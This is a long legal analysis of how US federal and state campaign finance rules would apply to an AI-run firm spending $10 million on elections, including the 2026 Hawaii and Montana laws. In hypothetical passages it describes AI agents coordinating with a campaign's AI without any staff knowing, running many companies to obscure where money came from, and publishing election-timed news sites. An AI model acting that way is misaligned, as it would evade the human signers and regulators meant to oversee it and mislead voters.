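If a court denied protection to ownerless firms, the government might not need a new law. The FEC could try to revive the ban on corporate election spending, which is still in the federal statute, for companies without human owners. It would first have to change its own rules and persuade a court that the 2010 Citizens United ruling left room for such an exception. To challenge the ban in court, an ownerless firm would have to reveal that it had no human owners, and the judge might then ask whether it was a lawful company.

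## Following a $10 million political budget through an AI-run firm

An AI-run firm with human owners avoids most of the constitutional doubts about an ownerless one, so it is a better test of what the campaign rules require in practice. In this hypothetical example, an American corporation has four shareholders, all US citizens, and one salaried manager. An AI system makes every business and political decision, and the shareholders, who are also the directors, approve whatever it proposes. The firm has $10 million to spend on federal elections in 2025 and 2026.

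An ordinary firm, also invented, has the same revenue and political budget. It employs several hundred managers and professionals, including ten executives rich enough to give a candidate the legal maximum. Each firm plans to spend $6 million on its own advertisements, give $3.9 million to a super PAC and use $100,000 to run a company PAC. The example's dollar limits and filing rules are real.

### Buying advertisements

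Suppose the AI picks a close Senate race in the November 3 election and buys $2 million of television time. It can study the polls, write the script, hire a production company and pay the bills. Federal campaign rules don't require a human to choose the candidate or take any of these other steps.

The manager can record the required on-air disclaimer in a few minutes. It is unsettled whether a synthetic voice would count.

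The firm must also report the purchase. *How do political committees and other persons report independent expenditures?*, a regulation in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), sets the deadlines. If the advertisement first airs on October 1, the FEC must receive a report by 11:59 p.m. on October 3. From October 15, each further $1,000 of advertising requires a report by the end of the next day, so a firm that keeps buying time may have to file almost daily. An AI system could easily prepare these reports.

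Each report includes a certification, under penalty of perjury, of whether the firm worked with a candidate or party. "The person who made the independent expenditure" must sign it, by hand or electronically. The eCFR's *Scope and Definitions* counts a corporation as a person but does not explain who signs for one. A general rule reproduced in LegalFix's *Formal requirements regarding reports and statements* requires "each individual" responsible for a filing to sign it, but independent expenditure reports sent by email have their own signature rule.

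A literal reader could therefore argue that the AI may sign for the firm. The question is unsettled, but the argument is weak because the threat of prosecution for perjury does little to deter a signer that nobody can imprison. A careful firm would therefore have its manager sign.

The manager would then be vouching for the AI's conduct. To certify honestly that the firm didn't coordinate with the campaign, the manager would need records of whom the AI contacted and what information it used. An officer of the ordinary firm also has to rely on colleagues, but can question them and ask them to confirm their answers in writing. The AI-run firm can still spend its full $6 million if it has one person willing to sign.

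### Giving to a super PAC or starting one

Giving $3.9 million to an existing super PAC takes even less human work. The FEC also lets companies give to a hybrid PAC's account for independent expenditures, which is separate from the account it uses for limited contributions to candidates. In either case, the committee reports the gift and the firm signs no FEC form. The firm's AI can choose the committee and order the payment.

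If the firm wants to control the advertisements without buying them itself, it can set up its own super PAC, but the committee must have a treasurer. According to the FEC's *Appointing a treasurer*, the treasurer signs every report and either authorizes spending or appoints someone else to do so. An earlier edition of the Code of Federal Regulations also requires the treasurer to certify, under penalty of perjury, that the committee's advertisements were independent.

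The eCFR's *Registration, Organization, and Recordkeeping by Political Committees* requires the committee to give the treasurer's name and address, but does not explicitly require the treasurer to be human. However, the duty to sign falls on an "individual", and the FEC can hold a treasurer personally liable, so the treasurer is plainly meant to be human. The treasurer may authorize an "agent" to approve spending. Whether software can be that agent is unsettled, but the treasurer would remain responsible for the reports either way.

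A treasurer who approves everything unread risks personal liability, which extends to treasurers who "intentionally deprive themselves of the operative facts" behind a violation. A cautious treasurer will therefore ask the AI questions and sometimes refuse a payment, so the committee would have at least one human check that the firm lacks.

The treasurer's post also creates a risk for a firm with one employee, because a committee may not raise or spend money without a treasurer. If the AI-run firm's manager held the post and quit in October, the super PAC would have to stop advertising until it found a replacement. The FEC recommends naming an assistant treasurer for this reason. The ordinary firm could choose one from its finance department, while the AI-run firm would probably hire an outside accountant.

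### The company PAC

The firm can spend the $100,000 for its company PAC on software, legal advice and letters asking for donations, but none of it can go to candidates. The money the PAC gives to candidates must come from people the firm is allowed to ask for donations.

In the example, the AI-run firm may ask ten people to give to its PAC: its four shareholders, its manager and one other adult in each of their households. If all ten give the maximum of $5,000 a year, the PAC collects $100,000 over two years. This is a generous assumption, because the gifts must be voluntary and some spouses will not want to give $10,000.

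The ordinary firm can legally ask 600 people to give to its PAC, counting managers, professionals, shareholders and their households. They could give up to $6 million over two years, 60 times as much, but most won't give anything. Briffault reports that corporate, trade association and other business PACs raised and spent more than $650 million in 2021 and 2022. Briffault counts 2,684 of these PACs, so the average was about $240,000 each. The ordinary firm would match that average if 150 people each gave $800 a year.

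The number of donors also affects how much a PAC can give each candidate. A PAC qualifies for the higher limit once it has been registered for six months, received money from more than 50 people and given to at least five federal candidates. The AI-run firm has only ten people to ask, so it can't expect to qualify. The table uses the limits in the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) and counts a primary and a general election.

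| Over two years | AI-run firm | Ordinary firm |
|---|---|---|
| People the PAC may ask | 10 | 600 |
| Money raised | $100,000 at most | $240,000 |
| Most it can give one candidate | $7,000 | $10,000 |
| Candidates it can support at the maximum | 14 | 24 |
| Most it can give one national party committee's main account | $88,600 | $30,000 |

The AI-run firm has the advantage in the last row because PACs that don't qualify for the higher candidate limit may give national parties $44,300 a year, while those that do may give only $15,000. Parties can now spend freely in coordination with their candidates, so a large gift to a party could be quite useful. But if the PAC knows that a party will spend a substantial part of the gift on one candidate, the gift counts toward the PAC's limit for that candidate.

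The AI-run firm has few ways to find more donors. It is not allowed to ask the employees of the law firms and consultancies it hires for donations, so the more work it sends outside, the fewer people it can ask. The FEC's *Twice-yearly solicitations of expanded class* allows companies to write to their other employees at home twice a year, but this firm has no other employees.

The firm's PAC could ask more people for money if the firm sold shares to the public. With 20,000 shareholders, it could ask all of them, although few might give. But the FEC counts people as stockholders only if they can direct how their voting stock is voted and have a right to dividends. If the owners had permanently signed away their votes to keep the AI in control, the PAC might not be allowed to ask them for money.

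### Personal gifts, events and meetings

The four shareholders can also give their own money directly to candidates. Each may give $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election, so together they can give one Senate candidate $28,000. The ordinary firm's ten rich executives can give the same candidate $70,000. With company PAC contributions included, the totals are $35,000 for the AI-run firm and $80,000 for the ordinary firm.

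If the AI-run firm pays no executive salaries and passes the savings to its owners, each owner may be far richer than the competitor's executives. That wealth doesn't make up for having fewer people, because the same contribution limit applies to each person. The owners could put their extra money into a super PAC, as some AI executives and investors have done. The AI can recommend a candidate to the owners, but the firm can't reimburse them for their contributions.

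Fundraising events make well-connected people more valuable. An executive who invites 20 friends to dinner with a candidate and persuades each to give the $3,500 maximum has raised $70,000. Nossaman's *Federal Election Cycle Contribution Limits Increased for 2025-2026* explains that campaigns must disclose any lobbyist who collects more than $23,300 for them from other donors. A lobbyist would pass that threshold with seven maximum gifts, so a campaign can easily tell which lobbyists are useful. The AI could write the invitations, but guests usually come because they know the host.

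The firm could pay a lobbyist to attend events and meetings, which would give it some of the access that executives provide. But the relationships would belong to the lobbyist, and other clients would compete for the lobbyist's attention. In the experiment on congressional offices, mentioning donors improved the chance of a senior meeting, but the advocacy group still had to find donors willing to attend. The AI-run firm has five people who could attend, but they may not be interested, and the campaign rules don't change that.

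### Foreign owners and a foreign-built AI

The budget would face a more serious obstacle if some of the people behind the firm were foreign. Foreign nationals may not contribute to candidates or buy election advertisements at any level of government. The ban covers foreign governments, foreign companies, and individuals who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents.

The FEC's *Foreign nationals* (2017) quotes the federal court in *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), which said the ban covers activity "closely tied to the voting process". Foreign nationals may not give money to candidates or parties, or pay for messages that expressly urge people to vote for or against a candidate. They may still spend money to argue about issues. A foreign company could pay for an advertisement explaining its view of AI regulation, but not for one telling voters to defeat a senator who disagrees.

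Foreign nationals also may not "directly or indirectly participate" in an American company's decisions about election spending, under the eCFR's *Prohibition on contributions, donations, expenditures, independent expenditures, and disbursements by foreign nationals*. In one case, four foreign directors and one American director of a US company voted to create a committee for political gifts and gave it $50,000. The American director was the committee's only member and chose the recipients. The FEC still found a violation because the foreign directors had helped establish and fund the committee. Those directors and the company paid a penalty.

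Suppose one of the firm's four shareholders is a French citizen living in Paris. The case suggests that this shareholder should not vote on the $10 million budget or help write the AI's political instructions, even if the AI later chooses every candidate alone. Giving an AI system money and a political goal is much like setting up the committee in that case.

A foreign-built AI is harder to classify. The software is not a foreign national, because the definition covers only individuals and organizations, but its developer may be one. If a foreign company released the model a year ago and has had no contact with the firm since, it is hard to argue that the company took part in choosing a Senate candidate. An FEC opinion allowed a foreign volunteer to design graphics and a website for a PAC, which gives some support for distinguishing between building a tool and deciding how to use it. But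 the opinion relied on an exemption for unpaid work, and AI developers normally charge for theirs.

The developer would be much closer to a violation if it ran the model on its own computers and changed the model's instructions before the election to favor certain candidates. That would fit the ordinary meaning of indirect participation. A model that acquired political leanings during training, long before the firm bought it, falls between these cases, and no ruling settles whether the ban covers it. A very broad reading of the ban would cause trouble even for American models, since foreign citizens often help build them. The FEC would therefore have good reason to ask whether a foreign developer influenced a particular spending decision, or at least meant to affect American elections.

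An AI-run firm owned by a foreign company faces a different problem. According to the FEC's *Foreign nationals*, the American subsidiary of a foreign company may run a PAC only if US citizens or permanent residents make all the decisions about it. For years, most commissioners applied a similar condition to such subsidiaries' other election activity and also required the money to come from American operations, according to National Law Review (2025). An AI system is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, so read literally, these conditions would stop it from making such decisions for a foreign-owned firm, although an American-owned firm faces no such requirement.

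The commissioners developed these conditions to keep foreign people out of the decisions, and may not have meant to exclude software. Until someone settles whether the conditions do exclude it, a foreign-owned firm could appoint a committee of Americans with real power over its election spending, though the AI would then no longer control that spending. The FEC accepted such a committee at a subsidiary where only one of the three directors was a US citizen.

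The Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute, argues in *Citizens United Gave Corporations, But Not Their Boards, the Authority To Spend* that a company's right to spend comes from its citizen shareholders, so each of them should have one vote on election spending, however many shares they own. Directors and managers currently make that decision. If the law changed this way, four American owners could easily hold a vote and approve the AI's budget. A listed company with thousands of shareholders would find it much harder to hold such a vote, so the change could put the ordinary firm at a disadvantage.

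### Federal contracts

A federal contract would block most of the budget for either firm. From the start of negotiations until the work is finished, a contractor may not use its own money for federal contributions, including gifts to super PACs, or for independent expenditures. If the AI-run firm began negotiating to sell software to the Defense Department, it would have to cancel the $3.9 million gift and the $6 million in advertisements.

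Contractors may keep their company PACs, because individuals supply the money those PACs give to candidates, and contractors' executives may still give personally. The contractor ban therefore hurts the AI-run firm more than its ordinary competitor, which would still have a $240,000 PAC and ten rich executives. The AI-run firm would have at most $100,000 in its PAC and four owners.

The firm doesn't become a federal contractor by buying AI from one. An AI company with a government contract can sell the firm its normal service at the normal price without making a contribution. Providing the service free or at a heavy discount for use in an election could be a contribution, which federal contractors are banned from making.

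### When the firm and the campaign use the same AI

Suppose the firm's AI runs on a commercial service, and the Senate candidate's campaign uses the same service to write speeches and choose audiences for its advertisements. If sharing the service made the firm's $2 million purchase coordinated with the campaign, the purchase would count as an illegal corporate contribution.

The most relevant test is the one for shared vendors in the eCFR's *What is a “coordinated communication”?*, which has three requirements:

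1. The firm hires a commercial vendor to create, produce or distribute the advertisement.
2. In the previous 120 days, the vendor has provided the candidate, the candidate's opponent or a party with certain services, such as polling, choosing audiences or developing advertisements.
3. The vendor uses or passes on information about the campaign's plans or needs, or information it used in its work for the campaign, and that information is material to the advertisement.

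An AI provider could well meet the first two requirements, because it sells a service that both customers use for the kinds of work on the list. The provider could reply that it only supplies a general tool, as a word-processing company does, and that its customers do the political work themselves. That reply is less convincing when the AI chooses the audience and writes the script without human help. The FEC has not settled which view is right.

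The third requirement matters most, because it depends on whether private information reaches the firm. If the provider keeps its customers' data separate, the firm's AI gets no information from the campaign's account. The firm's AI and the campaign's may still recommend the same suburbs and message, because they use the same model and public polls. Similar conclusions drawn from public information don't meet the test, though they could look like coordination to an outsider. The FEC puts the burden on the spender to show that its information was public, so the firm should keep a record of every source its AI consulted.

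Now suppose the provider trains its model on customers' conversations. The campaign's staff tell the AI that they will stop advertising in Cleveland on October 10. The updated model advises the firm to buy advertising time in Cleveland from October 11. The advice would meet the third requirement if it relied on what the campaign had disclosed, even if no employee of the provider knew. That reliance would be hard to prove, because the model might have reached the same conclusion from public advertising records.

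Vendors can protect themselves and their customers with a firewall, a written policy that stops information from passing between the team working for the spender and the team working for the campaign. The rule describes a barrier between "employees or consultants", so whether separate AI accounts would qualify is unsettled. The rule does not let the company buying the advertisement set up the firewall itself, so the AI-run firm would depend on its provider to adopt a suitable policy. If the firm instead ran a downloaded model on its own computers, it and the campaign would have no shared vendor.

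The rules on former campaign staff may not cover AI agents. They apply when a person who worked for the campaign in the previous 120 days brings inside information to the spender. If a campaign sold the firm an AI agent with its stored memory, the agent would carry the same information, but software does not fit the definition of a person. The FEC could still find that the campaign conveyed its plans to the firm through the sale, which another part of the coordination test covers.

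The riskiest case is direct contact between AI agents, in which the firm's AI proposes an advertisement to the campaign's AI and gets a favorable reply. An advertisement counts as coordinated when the spender suggests it and the campaign agrees, even if the advertisement uses only public information. It is unsettled whether a campaign has agreed if its software answered without any staff member knowing, but a campaign that lets software handle its messages would have a poor excuse. The firm's manager might then unknowingly sign a false statement that the spending was independent. Blocking the firm's AI from contacting campaigns would prevent this, and a firm that had no political contacts to begin with would lose little.

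A firm could normally ask the FEC for an advisory opinion on such questions before spending any money, but the FEC can't issue one until it regains its quorum.

### Setting up more companies

An AI system could form and run 100 companies with little extra staff, but this would not increase what the firm may legally spend. One company can already give a super PAC $3.9 million, the same total as 100 companies giving $39,000 each. The extra companies might make the money's source harder to trace, but using them for that purpose could be illegal.

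Congress prevented companies from using subsidiaries to multiply the amount they can give candidates. Its "anti-proliferation rules", as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit called them in 1987, treat all the PACs of a company and its subsidiaries as a single committee. If the AI-run firm set up ten subsidiaries, each with a PAC that could give a candidate $7,000 over the primary and general elections, the ten PACs could give $70,000 without these rules but only $7,000 combined under them. Contributions to the PACs are also limited jointly, so a shareholder may give the ten PACs a total of $5,000 a year, according to the FEC's *Affiliation and contribution limits*.

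The firm can't avoid this by making the companies look separate on paper. PACs are automatically affiliated if the same person or group controls them. In less obvious cases, the FEC considers ten factors, including shared officers, one organization's power over another's decisions, and similar contribution patterns.

These factors are hard to apply if ten companies with different owners all hire the same AI to run them. The AI might choose the same candidates for every company, and their contributions would then follow very similar patterns. But similarity counts only as evidence of a relationship between the companies, and companies that merely buy the same software may have none. The case for affiliation would be stronger if one AI system managed all ten together and moved money among them. The FEC has not ruled on either arrangement.

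Splitting a company can help with the contractor ban. In past opinions, the FEC has let the parent of a federal contractor give if the parent was a genuinely separate company with enough income from other business. The AI-run firm could put its government work in a subsidiary and pay for politics with income from its other customers. This would protect its $10 million budget without adding to it, and the ordinary firm could do the same.

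### The two firms compared

The final table assumes that neither firm has a federal contract or a foreign owner, so both can spend their full $10 million. The only dollar losses are therefore in gifts from individuals, which company money can't replace.

| Channel | Legal for the AI-run firm? | Steps that need a person | Capacity lost compared with the ordinary firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own advertisements | Yes, without limit | Voicing the disclaimer and signing reports; whether software could do either is unsettled | None |
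| Gift to an existing super PAC | Yes, without limit | None under the campaign rules, though the super PAC needs its own treasurer | None |
| Its own super PAC | Yes, without limit | A treasurer, who signs reports and can refuse payments | None, unless the treasurer's post falls vacant |
| Company PAC | Yes, within limits | A treasurer and voluntary donors | At least $140,000 of $240,000, or 58%; $3,000 of $10,000 per candidate |
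| Personal gifts | Yes, within limits, if people use their own money | Every gift | $42,000 of $70,000 per candidate, or 60% |
| Fundraising events and meetings | Yes | Hosts, guests and people to attend | Probably most of it, though a hired lobbyist could recover some |

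## Hawaii and Montana remove the corporate power to spend

Both firms' $10 million budgets depend on company law as well as campaign law, because a company has only the powers granted by the state that created it. In 2026 Hawaii's legislature and Montana's voters used this principle to try to end corporate election spending without overturning *Citizens United*. Montana's law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027 and Hawaii's on July 1, 2027, but opponents have asked federal courts to block both.

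### Powers and rights

The theory comes from Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, a former FEC lawyer. In *Testimony Presented Before the Minnesota House Commerce Finance and Policy Committee*, Moore (2026) argues that the Supreme Court has often considered whether companies have a right to spend on politics, but never whether a state must give them the power to do so.

A power is the legal ability to do something, such as own land or sign a contract. A right limits how far the government may interfere when someone does it. Unlike a person, who can speak without anyone's permission, a company has no powers until a statute grants them. Citizens United, the nonprofit that won in 2010, was incorporated in Virginia, which gives its corporations the same powers as an individual to do whatever is necessary or convenient for their business. Moore thinks that if Virginia had withheld the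 power to spend on elections, the group would have had no lawful act for the First Amendment to protect. Lawyers call an act beyond a company's powers *ultra vires*, and it can be legally void.

The idea goes back at least to 1819, when Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that a corporation has "only those properties which the charter of its creation confers upon it". Legislatures in that period granted charters one at a time and kept the powers narrow. In Bloomberg Government's *Dark Money Critics Wield Corporate Law Against Citizens United* (2026), the law professor Jill Fisch said that states later loosened these limits to compete for business, and that nobody had considered the original limits unconstitutional. But the early cases Moore cites were about a college's charter and a bridge company's privileges, so they didn't settle whether a state may withhold a power because it disapproves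 of the speech that would follow.

Moore also relies on a footnote in Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Citizens United*. Scalia wrote that old limits on corporate powers had nothing to do with whether government could suppress spending that a company's charter authorized. Moore infers that a state may void spending that a charter does not authorize. The footnote doesn't establish this, because Scalia set the question aside.

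A company with a bank account can pay for an advertisement even if its charter doesn't allow it, so the state has to forbid the payment and punish it. Moore compares companies to people, who can't fly by flapping their arms whatever rights a court gives them, but the comparison is misleading because no law is needed to stop people from flying. A judge may see little difference between punishing the payment and the ban the Supreme Court struck down in 2010.

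### What the two laws cover

Hawaii's legislators passed their bill at the last minute, intending to fix its problems in 2027, according to Honolulu Civil Beat's *Lines Being Drawn On Citizens United Might Surprise You* (2026). Governor Josh Green signed it on May 14, 2026, as Act 11.

Montana's organizers first proposed an amendment to the state constitution. The state's supreme court rejected it because it combined at least two changes that voters had a right to vote on separately, as Daily Inter Lake (2026) reports. The organizers also drafted an ordinary statute, Initiative 194. Business groups challenged the initiative, but News From The States reports that the court unanimously declined to review its constitutionality before the vote. On November 3, voters approved the initiative by about 65 percent to 34.

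The table compares Hawaii's Act 11, published as the State Legislature's *Relating to the Powers of Artificial Persons* (2026), with the text of Montana's initiative in the Secretary of State's *Ballot Language for Initiative No. 194 (I-194)*.

| | Hawaii's Act 11 | Montana's Initiative 194 |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses covered | Corporations, LLCs, limited partnerships, limited liability partnerships, cooperatives and credit unions | Any entity that owes its existence, legal status or limited liability to Montana law |
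| Nonprofits | Covered | Covered |
| Out-of-state entities | Covered if they do business, own property or finance election activity in Hawaii | Covered on the same terms in Montana |
| News exemption | News, commentary and editorials from broadcasters, newspapers, magazines, blogs and similar outlets | News, commentary and editorials from any outlet |
| Penalties | Officials may suspend or dissolve the entity, bar it from state contracts or revoke its state tax exemption | The entity loses limited liability and other privileges, and must surrender what it spent to regain them |
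| If a court strikes down the out-of-state rule | The whole Act falls | The rest survives |

Both laws cover spending for or against candidates, parties, political committees and ballot questions. A company could not give to a super PAC active in state races, although the super PAC could still spend money from individuals. The news exemptions don't apply to outlets that a candidate, party or political committee owns or controls. Neither law restricts lobbying. A company could apparently also still pay to gather signatures for a ballot measure, because the bans cover a question only once officials certify it or submit it to voters.

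The out-of-state rule is essential because nearly 70 percent of the 500 largest American companies are Delaware corporations. But Moore's theory is weakest here, since Hawaii did not create those companies and can't redefine them. Both laws address this by treating any outside company that pays for election activity in the state, even a single advertisement, as doing business there. Daniel Greenwood, a law professor at Hofstra University, thinks Montana's measure has the best chance if it is clearly about regulating Montana corporations.

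Hawaii's legislators wrote the Act so that all of it becomes void if a court strikes down its rule on out-of-state companies, probably so that local companies would not be barred from spending while outside companies continued. Montana's law has no such provision, so if a court struck down only its out-of-state rule, a firm could avoid the law by registering in Delaware.

The penalties also differ. Hawaii's attorney general and its director of commerce and consumer affairs can choose among several penalties, the most severe of which is dissolving the company. In Montana, a company that breaks the law automatically forfeits its privileges, so its owners could become personally liable for its debts. A Delaware company would keep its limited liability under Delaware law, but Montana's attorney general could ask a court to stop its spending and make it surrender the money. Montana's initiative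 also makes the prohibited payment void, so neither side has enforceable rights. A television station that ran a company's advertisement on credit might be unable to collect, which gives stations a reason to refuse such advertisements.

### The case against the laws

The constitutional scholar Ilya Shapiro told Bloomberg Government that the plan would probably fail under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions. Under this doctrine, a government may not require people to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even if it could refuse the benefit altogether. Shapiro argues that Montana makes people give up free speech to form a company. The *Citizens United* majority had already rejected a similar bargain.

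The wording of both laws makes this objection harder to answer. Montana's initiative describes the lack of spending power as "a condition of state-conferred legal status and charter privileges", and takes limited liability away from companies that spend. Hawaii's legislators justified Act 11 partly by citing companies' tax benefits and limited liability. Their conference committee also weakened the claim that the Act only defines powers, by replacing language that revoked and regranted companies' powers with a prohibition on spending (committee report, Hawaii State Legislature, 2026). Parts of the final Act still define powers, but the section on limited liability partnerships simply forbids election activity.

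Greenwood defends the approach by arguing that courts usually treat doing business in a state as a privilege. He thinks the unconstitutional conditions doctrine makes little sense in company law because nobody understands its limits. After Marshall's 1819 ruling, every state reserved the right to change its companies' charters, and Greenwood believes a decision against Montana would cast doubt on those provisions. Moore hopes fear of such disruption will make the Supreme Court hesitate.

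The risk seems smaller than they suggest, because the justices could rule only that a state may not single out political speech when it withdraws corporate powers. Other changes to company law would be unaffected. Floyd Abrams, a lawyer who helped win *Citizens United*, considers the measure a direct limit on speech, so he sees no need for the conditions doctrine. The challengers have the stronger position under the Court's current rulings, although none has decided the exact question Moore raises.

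Nonprofits also object that residents could not pool their money through a nonprofit to oppose a ballot measure, as Reason's *Hawaii's end run around ‘Citizens United’ faces a First Amendment roadblock* (2026) explains. Owen Yeates, a lawyer for the challengers, argues there that people use corporations to exercise their own rights, citing Supreme Court cases going back to *NAACP v. Alabama* in 1958.

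The Grassroot Institute of Hawaii, a free-market think tank, publishes research that often identifies officials' policy positions. In *Act 11*, the institute warns that officials could treat such work as indirect support for or opposition to a candidate. It also objects that the news exemption lets the state choose favored speakers. Justice Kennedy made a similar argument about media companies in 2010. Labor unions also opposed the bill.

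Supporters reply that people keep their own rights. State Senator Jarrett Keohokalole told Maui Now that the Act does not regulate how natural persons speak, petition or associate. People can still spend their own money or join a political committee. But Kennedy rejected a similar argument about company PACs in 2010.

Supporters face another difficulty because Moore himself thinks the Court in *Citizens United* recognized the combined rights of the citizens who formed the nonprofit, rather than a right of the corporation itself. If so, Hawaii is restricting rights it did not create. That objection has little force for a company with no human members, so the powers theory would be easiest to defend against an algorithmic entity. Under both laws, valid applications survive if a court strikes down others, except under Hawaii's special rule for out-of-state entities. A court could therefore protect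 membership groups and still let Montana enforce its law against an ownerless company.

The watchdog CREW and the Campaign Legal Center filed a brief supporting Hawaii. CREW's *The problems Citizens United created support Hawaii’s innovative solution* says that the Court expected independence, disclosure and shareholder control to restrain corporate spending, and that all three have failed. This explains well why a state would want such a law, but in 2012 the Supreme Court struck down Montana's old ban despite similar evidence.

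### The lawsuits

The Grassroot Institute sued Hawaii on June 5, 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, sued on September 24 (*U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights*, 2026). The national ACLU, a civil liberties group, also sided with the challengers, which led one member to resign publicly, as Silvert explains in *The ACLU Didn't Need To Join This Fight* (2026).

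Federal judge Leslie Kobayashi presides over both cases. The two challengers want a preliminary injunction, which would stop Hawaii from enforcing the Act while the cases continue. According to *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (Wing, 2026), a page published by supporters of the Act, Kobayashi heard the Grassroot Institute's request on October 13. She later canceled a hearing on the Chamber's request, planning to decide it from the written arguments. She had not ruled on either request by November 13.

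Hawaii is defending a law that its attorney general, Anne Lopez, opposed. According to the Grassroot Institute, she had warned legislators that it "is likely impossible to defend". The state has since asked the judge to dismiss the institute's case and opposed the Chamber's request. Lopez's term ends on December 7, and Governor Green has nominated Matthew Dvonch to replace her. In *Will Hawaiʻi AG Defend New Rules On Money In Politics?*, Fukumoto (2026) urges state senators to ask Dvonch where he stands on the Act before they vote on his nomination.

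In Montana, opponents filed *Frontier Institute v. Knudsen* on election night, 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result. *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (Mabie, 2026) lists the plaintiffs as two conservative policy groups, their affiliates and the state Republican Party's central committee. The party uses company contributions to pay for independent expenditures and says the initiative would significantly reduce its funds. The plaintiffs also argue that the initiative's vague wording leaves groups unsure what they may do.

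Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, will not defend the measure, according to *AG Knudsen won't defend Montana political spending in federal court* (Ambarian, 2026). Its sponsors have asked to defend it themselves, according to *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban on corporate* (O'Brien, 2026).

Even if the judge lets the sponsors in, they may be unable to appeal if they lose. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the sponsors of a California initiative could not appeal a ruling against it after state officials declined to do so. A loss in the trial court could therefore end the Montana case before any higher court considered Moore's theory, and Hawaii's cases may offer a better chance of a full answer. Even if the sponsors won, enforcement would be a problem because the initiative assigns it to the attorney general.

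### How the laws would affect an AI-run firm

A rule against political spending by AI would require officials to prove that software made the decision to spend. The Hawaii and Montana laws depend on legal form, so officials need only show that a covered company paid for election activity. These laws would cover Bayern's two LLCs that own each other, even if nobody knew that software controlled them. Most state laws denying AI personhood do not cover this arrangement.

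The laws do not make hidden donors easier to find. If a firm gave money to a distant nonprofit that later gave to a super PAC, officials would still have to trace it. A national super PAC creates a similar difficulty even when it names its donors. Suppose an AI-run firm in Delaware gives $3.9 million to a super PAC that spends $200,000 of it in Montana. Montana's initiative covers outside companies that indirectly finance political spending in the state, but it does not restrict the lawful activities of federal political committees. The firm could argue that it supported a national committee and had no part in the decision to spend in Montana.

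Montana's automatic penalty, the loss of limited liability, would do little to deter an ownerless company. It deters other companies because creditors could take the owners' homes and savings. Hawaii's power to dissolve the company is a more serious threat, although the software running it might already control another company.

Both laws leave some legal forms uncovered or in doubt:

- **Trusts.** A trust holds property that a trustee manages for someone else's benefit. Montana covers trusts only as far as state law gives them limited liability or a similar privilege because of their form. Hawaii's Act mentions business trusts in a definition but has no section restricting them.
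- **Partnerships.** Hawaii covers limited partnerships and registered limited liability partnerships but has no section on ordinary partnerships, whose partners are personally liable for debts. Montana's broader definition may include them. Two LLCs could not safely use an ordinary partnership to avoid Hawaii's ban, because they would still be financing election activity indirectly.

Individuals are a much larger exception. Mangan, who leads the group behind Montana's initiative, says its purpose is to let only individuals spend on elections. Suppose the AI-run firm with four shareholders wants to spend $1 million on Montana legislative races. It could pay each owner a $250,000 dividend, and the owners could buy advertisements with whatever remained after tax. But the money would belong to them, so they could instead keep it or support someone else. Montana's exemption requires individuals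 to act "solely in an individual capacity", and officials could argue that owners who had promised to follow the AI's instructions were not doing so.

A listed company with thousands of shareholders could not easily do the same. Laws aimed at corporate power might therefore restrict a large ordinary company more than an AI-run firm with a few rich owners. An algorithmic entity would lose the most, because it has no owners to pay. The opposition campaign quoted by Ballotpedia complained that the initiative leaves billionaires free to spend. Moore accepts this but argues that billionaires would at least have to spend openly instead of through shell companies.

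An AI-run firm might also start a news site. Both exemptions protect commentary and editorials, and Hawaii's list includes blogs. An AI system could write local news cheaply and publish endorsements before an election. The news must be "bona fide", or genuine, but neither law defines the term. A site that appeared a month before the election and wrote only about one candidate would probably not qualify, but one that covered school boards and road repairs all year would be hard to exclude.

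The laws may apply to few federal races. Montana's text covers any "election held in this state", which appears to include elections for Congress, and Mabie reports that it does. But federal campaign law overrides state law on federal elections, so challengers could argue that the initiative cannot apply to those elections. The reach of Hawaii's Act depends on its definition of "candidate", which comes from the state's campaign finance law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce describes the Act as covering state elections and ballot initiatives. Even if both laws applied to congressional elections, the two states elect only four House members and four senators, so the firm could spend its whole $10 million federal budget elsewhere.

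### Amending the Constitution or requiring human approval

A constitutional amendment could let Congress and every state limit corporate political spending, and the Supreme Court could not strike it down for conflicting with the First Amendment. It could also cover rich individuals, whom the state laws do not cover. But an amendment normally needs approval by two thirds of both houses of Congress and then ratification by 38 states, while a state can change its own company law through its legislature or a popular vote. By March 2026, lawmakers in ten states besides Montana had introduced similar bills, though Virginia's had already stalled. A Supreme Court ruling against the legal theory behind these measures could defeat all of them.

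A narrower rule would let companies keep spending if a named human approved each payment and accepted responsibility for it. Neither Hawaii nor Montana adopted such a rule. The closest proposal discussed so far is the Center for American Progress's plan for shareholders to vote on election spending, which would require human approval but not a named person for each payment. Hoel and Aguirre's call for control by natural persons is broader. The FEC already applies a similar rule to the PACs of foreign-owned companies.

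A human approval rule would probably be easier to defend in court than a ban, because it would leave every company with human decision-makers free to speak. It would add only some paperwork for nonprofits. An ownerless company would have to hire someone to comply, and that person could refuse to approve the spending.

A signature doesn't show who made the decision, so the four shareholders in the example, who already approve whatever the AI proposes, could meet the rule without changing anything. Approval would mean more if the rule required signers to see the AI's reasons and the source of the money, gave them the power to stop the payment, and penalized them for approving an illegal one. Even then, a well-informed owner might agree with every choice the AI made.
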